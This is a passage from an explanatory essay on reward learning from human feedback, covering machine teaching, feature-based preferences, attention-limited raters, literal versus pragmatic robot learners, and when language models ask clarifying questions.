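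When a rater compares two answers, the system usually picks the pair, which limits what she can teach. A teacher who wanted to show that she values brevity could look for two answers that differ only in length, but a rater has to judge whichever pair she gets. Her choice gives at most one bit of information. She will normally pick the answer she thinks is better whether she is trying to teach or just stating a preference, so a pragmatic learner can infer almost nothing extra from her choice.

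Research on machine teaching gives some idea of the disadvantages of this. Researchers in this field study how a teacher who already knows the answer can choose the shortest lesson that leads a given learner to it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied Jeon and colleagues' formula to a teacher who makes no mistakes, so that each piece of feedback rules out every reward function that contradicts it.

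With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most, because a demonstrated route must be at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two routes, including two bad ones, whereas demonstrations show only the best. Emergency stops ruled out the least in both cases, since each compares a route only with a shortened version of itself. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulations, where demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons were better for refining the result.

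Even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave some questions unanswered. A robot that has only worked in houses without rugs can't learn what its owner thinks of rugs. Larian and colleagues' method therefore picks a varied set of environments first, then the most informative feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each, 10 of which the learner never saw during the lesson. On these 10, the learner's regret was zero or close to it with every kind of feedback. Its regret was higher when the same amount of feedback was chosen at random.

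When the feedback was random, the learner got more information about lava from emergency stops than from comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Random pairs of answers could waste a rater's time in the same way. But the teacher in these tests was a program that knew the true reward function and every training layout, so the tests don't show how well a person would choose.

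### Asking which features mattered

If the rater can't choose the pair, the system can at least ask her to explain her choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, using random pairs of mushrooms that had six features, such as colour, smell and weight. Their method asks the rater which mushroom she prefers, which version of each feature she prefers, and which features mattered to her choice. She chooses what to mention in the last answer, so what she leaves out is informative.

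Suppose the teacher prefers a lightweight green mushroom to a heavy red one and mentions only colour. The learner infers that weight made no difference, and adds an example with the weights swapped, in which a heavy green mushroom is preferred to a lightweight red one. Training on both examples pushes the learned value of weight towards zero. If the teacher mentions only one of the six features, the learner can swap the other five in up to 31 combinations, so a single answer can produce 32 training examples.

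With simulated raters, this method needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives to learn accurate rewards, and it helped most when only one feature mattered. It also did better than comparisons alone on the flight descriptions that Lin and colleagues collected. In that test, GPT-4 identified the features each customer mentioned.

Peng and colleagues then split 36 people equally between three kinds of question. Each person judged 30 pairs using reward functions the researchers supplied. The full method again learned best. People who used it didn't take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only picked mushrooms. People who answered the questions about features but wrote no descriptions were slower and more frustrated. This is odd, because people using the full method answered those questions too. With 12 people in each group, the difference may be due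 to chance.

The inference from omission can also go wrong. A rater who mentions only colour may care about weight too, but less. The swapped example would still be correct, since colour would decide both cases, but the learner would treat weight as worthless and have no basis for choosing between two green mushrooms. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the values the rater saw, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. As with "some" and "not all", the inference requires a speaker who knows the facts. These participants had the reward function in front of them, but people judging by their own taste may not know what influenced them.

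### Close votes and hidden differences

The shopper with the peanuts failed to notice one of the packets. A rater sees both answers but may fail to notice what is wrong with one of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by giving each pair of answers its own β:

ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

R is the value the rater would give an answer after careful thought, and β is higher when the difference between two answers is easier to notice. η covers habits, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. An evenly split vote may mean that the answers are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that few raters spotted. Ordinary training treats both cases as a small difference in value. Collecting more votes doesn't separate the two explanations, because even without such habits the split depends only on β times the difference in value.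 Halving β also roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better.

Xing proves that a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if most raters are right about every pair. In an example with invented figures, answer A is long and correct, B is short and correct but less complete, and C is long and contains a wrong number. Raters prefer A to B 55% of the time. They prefer B to C 90% of the time, because the right number is easy to see in B, which exposes C's mistake. They prefer A to C only 60% of the time, because the right number is deep in A's long explanation.

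No set of scores fits all three results, because scores that matched the first two would predict that A beats C 92% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their overall share of wins, which is 57.5% for A and 67.5% for B. It therefore ranks B first, although A is better and most raters preferred A to B.

Xing studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models, and found inconsistencies that no single set of scores could fit. They were larger than chance would explain, but raters with different tastes can produce them, as can limited attention. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the example of three answers that beat one another in a circle, each by two votes to one.

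How a reward model handles that circle of preferences depends on which answers it can distinguish. If it can't distinguish the first answer from the third, it has to give them the same score and misses a real preference, but if it can distinguish all three, no set of scores fits the circle. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the total error was often lowest when the model distinguished answers at an intermediate level of detail. The linguists' question about which alternatives count as different therefore applies to reward models too.

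Xing also studied visual judgements with recorded response times. The choices and times together gave more information about how large the difference was than the choices alone. A rater's hesitation might therefore be useful when training a reward model on close votes. It may be less useful for hidden faults, because a rater who hasn't noticed a fault has no reason to hesitate over it.

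## What happens when the learner misjudges the teacher

A learner can know every option a person had and still misread her choice if it misjudges why she made it. It may think she was just doing the task when she was teaching, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these mistakes does more harm.

### A walker who stays on the pavement

In one example, a robot watches a person walk past a lawn. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed, but at first it gives even odds that walking on the grass is too. The person stays on the pavement.

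Suppose a robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be off limits or allowed, and then sees a person walk around it. A literal walker goes around the grass every time if it is off limits, and half the time if it is allowed. A robot that expects a literal walker therefore raises its belief that the grass is off limits from 1/2 to 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A pedagogic walker would always cross the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was. A robot that expects a pedagogic walker therefore becomes certain that the grass is off limits.

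If the literal robot is wrong about the walker, it stays at 2/3 when it could have been certain. If the pragmatic robot is wrong about her, it becomes certain even though there is still a one in three chance that the grass is fine. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so the robot would have no explanation if she crossed the lawn the next day.

The cost of these errors depends on what the robot does next. Suppose (with invented figures) that a shortcut across the grass earns 3 points if the grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't, while going round earns nothing. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot expects 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a point from the shortcut, so it takes it. The pragmatic robot goes round. Both take the shortcut if they saw her on the grass. On average, they earn:

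| | She is teaching | She is only walking |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |

### A ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in the same order, allowing for ties, in any game where the human and the robot share a reward. Let U(H, R) be the average reward of a human H and a robot R. H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, H₁ is the pedagogic human, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot. Then

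U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each sign:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her.
2. H₁ is trying to help R₀, and does at least as well with it as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.

The proof requires the robots to respond as well as possible, but the human only has to improve on the literal human, so the teacher can make many mistakes. The second line fails if the teacher's efforts backfire. This would happen, for example, if a teacher looped over safe tiles to teach the robot about them and a literal robot concluded that the teacher enjoyed looping.

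The ranking shows that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching a pragmatic one. But a designer chooses the robot, not whether the person teaches. For the designer, the ranking means that the literal robot has the better worst case, though it may do worse on average. In the lawn example, the pragmatic robot scores half a point more than the literal one when the person is teaching and a quarter point less when she isn't, so it does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

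### The ranking tested on people

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. In that experiment, some of the 60 participants did the task and others showed which colours were safe. Each robot guessed a person's reward function from her path. The pragmatic robot used Ho and colleagues' later model of a teacher, with the settings that had best matched people's demonstrations.

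The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the ranking predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though this difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot was more accurate when simulated teachers followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

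One possibility was that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

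They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and simply doing the task from one step to the next. The best single estimate for everyone was that people followed the pedagogic model in half their steps, and the pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time with people simulated this way. When each person was simulated with a separate estimate, its accuracy again fell to 90%. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average person's teaching only half the time.

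Even at 90%, though, the pragmatic robot beat the literal one in these simulations. So the mixture of strategies can't fully explain why it didn't beat the literal robot with real people, who must have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan consider this the best reason to prefer a literal robot, since nobody can list all those ways in advance.

That seems a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment and a difference that could be due to chance. The task also suited the literal robot, because no colour could be worth more than zero, so the robot could never conclude that a teacher was looping for enjoyment. The data do show that a model can fit people's behaviour fairly well and still give a pragmatic robot no advantage.

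### Better predictions, worse inferences

The pragmatic robot's guesses were no more accurate when it used a better model of people, in which they switch between strategies. That model predicted the teaching group's steps far better than either pure model, even when one of the strategies had a weight of only 1%. This is probably because a pure model gives almost no chance to some of the steps people took, and a single such step ruins its fit to the whole path.

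Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how this can happen. A person has one of two goals, A or B, and can go left, straight on or right. The table shows what people did on nine occasions and the probabilities that two models give to each action, in the order left, straight on, right.

| Goal | What people did | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
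| B | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

The first model matches people's behaviour exactly, and gives the whole record four times the probability that the second does. But the second is better at inferring goals. Both models treat left as proof of A and right as proof of B, so they differ only when someone goes straight on. A robot that thinks the goals equally likely beforehand then gives each goal 1/2 under the first model. Under the second, it gives B a probability of 2/3, and B was in fact the goal on two of those three occasions. The probability given to all three true goals is 1/8 under the first model and 4/27 under the second. (The paper prints the second figure as 8/81, which would reverse the result, but this is a slip in an exponent.)

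The first model does worse here because the robot assumed that the goals were equally common, although B was the goal on six of the nine occasions. The second model's mistake happens to cancel this error. With the right prior, the first model would do just as well.

A wrong prior isn't the only possible cause. A model's predictions cover everything a person does, but a robot can infer goals only from behaviour that differs between them. A model might predict better because it captures how people wander about regardless of which colours are safe. If it is less accurate about the few steps that do depend on the safe colours, the robot's guesses will get worse. Milli and Dragan mention fitting the model directly to the task of inferring goals, but that is much harder to compute.

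### Does a pragmatic robot leave people more control?

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac argue that people's control over the outcome matters as well as the robot's accuracy. In their view, a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is wrong.

Their block-building game can be used to test this claim. Goal A needs two side blocks, and goal B needs one side block and one top block. The robot again starts with a belief of 0.2 that the human wants A. Lazarski and Fisac don't report the comparison below, which was calculated separately using their table of rewards. It assumes that neither player makes mistakes and that the human does want A 20% of the time.

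| Human | Robot | Points if she wants A | Points if she wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages match Milli and Dragan's ranking. A literal human scores 1.6 points with the literal robot and 1.2 with the pragmatic one, but only the pragmatic robot ever builds A.

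"Responds more" is an odd description of how the pragmatic robot achieves this, because the robot makes the same move whatever she does. It takes a side block to mean A and a top block to mean B, and the right reply to either is a side block, so her own block determines the shape. The literal robot does react to her block, but only to complete B.

This control can lead to the wrong outcome when the human doesn't know she has it. A literal human who wants B puts her block at the side half the time, because she thinks its position makes no difference, and the pragmatic robot then builds A.

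Which robot serves a literal human better depends on whether the robot's prior is right. If she actually wants A with probability f, she can expect 2(1 − f) points with the literal robot and 1 + f with the pragmatic one, so the pragmatic robot is better when f is above 1/3. A robot might have learned its prior of 0.2 in other people's homes and then work for an owner who always wants A. The literal robot would earn her no points, at least until it revised its prior. The ranking assumes that the robot knows how common each goal is, so the argument about control is strongest where that assumption is doubtful.

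### What teachers get wrong about learners

The model of a pedagogic human also assumes that she knows what the learner might be thinking. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested this in *When teaching breaks down* (2018), using a machine that lights up when two particular blocks, B and E, are on it together. Twenty people who knew the rule picked examples for people who didn't. On average, they gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7.

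Each set of examples went to ten learners. Only half of the 200 learners could say, with at most one mistake, which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would work. Some had the right kind of rule but the wrong blocks. Another 45 had the wrong kind of rule, for example that the distance between the blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell a word.

Aboody and colleagues gave the same examples to a model learner based on Shafto and colleagues' equations. When the learner considered only 30 simple rules, it could identify the right one from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When it considered 120 rules, including some that combined "and" with "or", it could identify the right one from only five teachers' examples.

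A second experiment confirmed this. Another 200 people first learned how two similar machines worked, which suggested that only the choice of blocks mattered, and then saw the same examples. Of these people, 75% described the rule correctly, compared with 52% before, and the number who gave the wrong kind of rule fell from 45 to 7.

The pragmatic assumption did help the model learner a little. A version that treated the examples as random needed about one more example on average. It also reached 95% confidence in the right rule with only 13 of the teachers instead of 15 when it considered 30 rules, and with two instead of five when it considered 120. So real teachers' choices can be informative even when the teachers misjudge their learners.

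The danger is greater for a machine that considers possibilities no teacher would think of. A teacher who has never wondered whether the spacing of the blocks matters won't vary it in her examples. A literal learner would stay undecided about spacing, but a pragmatic learner might conclude that it matters, reasoning that a helpful teacher would have shown if it didn't.

Choosing teachers who are good at the task may not lead to better teaching. Guo and Thompson, in *Learning and teaching are uncorrelated in an algorithm transmission task*, found no correlation between how well people learned a procedure and how well they taught it. A robot that sees someone work efficiently therefore can't assume that she will choose her demonstrations equally well.

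### Adjusting to the speaker

People treat some speakers as more deliberate than others. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg found that listeners took the speaker's reasoning ability into account in reference games where the supposed speakers were children and adults. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews similar evidence. In one experiment, a speaker looked in a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. When the speaker was not a native English speaker, people were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability rather than unwillingness.

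Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models make this kind of adjustment. A model built structures from coloured blocks, following 20 instructions from each of two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker left out a colour or a number in 12 of her instructions. Pia's missing detail always matched the structure just built, as a listener would expect, but Lisa's did not match in eight of the 12 cases. After each attempt, the model was shown what the speaker had meant.

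All three models were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.1 lowered its ratings by 0.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.1. In a second version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the model could pay 5 points to ask a question. A builder that knew both speakers' habits would ask Lisa about all 12 gaps and Pia about none, for 340 points. One that always asked would earn 280, and one that never asked would earn 240, if they made no other mistakes. The models did this:

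| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had distinguished most clearly between the speakers but produced almost no questions, while the other two models produced many but hardly differentiated by speaker. In an earlier study with the same instructions, 40 human participants, half of the total, asked at least one question. They asked questions about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, although nobody replied.

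The models' explanations suggest one reason for the failure. They described Lisa as leaving things out more often, but both speakers did so equally often, and only Lisa's omissions were misleading. All three models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, the result is a warning to designers against treating a model's stated confidence as a substitute for a good decision about when to ask.

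### Making intentions easier to read

A learner could try to infer from the evidence whether someone is teaching, much as I-SABL inferred what a trainer's silence meant. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) gives a simpler rule for a simulated learner that watches a tutor pick up coloured balls. Purple balls are the most common, so a tutor who wasn't choosing carefully would often pick them. If she picks them less often than expected five times in a row, the learner concludes that she is avoiding them on purpose and that they don't help with any goal. The rule keeps the learner from reading too much into a single choice, but it needs a good estimate of what someone who wasn't teaching would do, and a human tutor might avoid purple balls for other reasons.

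Another remedy is to make the robot's inference depend less on whether the person is trying to teach. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have a robot steer people towards what they call critical decision points, where different goals call for different next actions. On the lawn, such a point might be where the pavement takes a long way round. Anyone allowed on the grass would cut across, whether or not she was trying to teach, so her choice would be informative even to a literal robot.

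To find these points, the robot keeps a set of plausible ways to pursue each goal and calculates how much they disagree about the person's next action:

M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the average distribution of next actions under goal i, D measures how far two distributions differ, and the sum covers every pair of goals. The robot then plans several moves ahead, balancing progress on the task against what it would learn. Ghose and colleagues tested the method on cooking with up to 30 possible meals and on a game of hide-and-seek, in simulation and with real robots. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. The method doesn't depend on cooperation, so it suits hide-and-seek, where the person is trying not to help. But it requires a list of possible goals that includes the right one, and it assumes that a person's goal doesn't change partway through.

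Milli and Dragan propose making robots easier to teach. They suggest that a simpler robot may be better if people can more easily predict what it will learn from them. Users of the program synthesisers had this kind of help because they saw the system's guesses. The teachers in Aboody and colleagues' study did not, and they never found out that some of their learners were trying to spell words.
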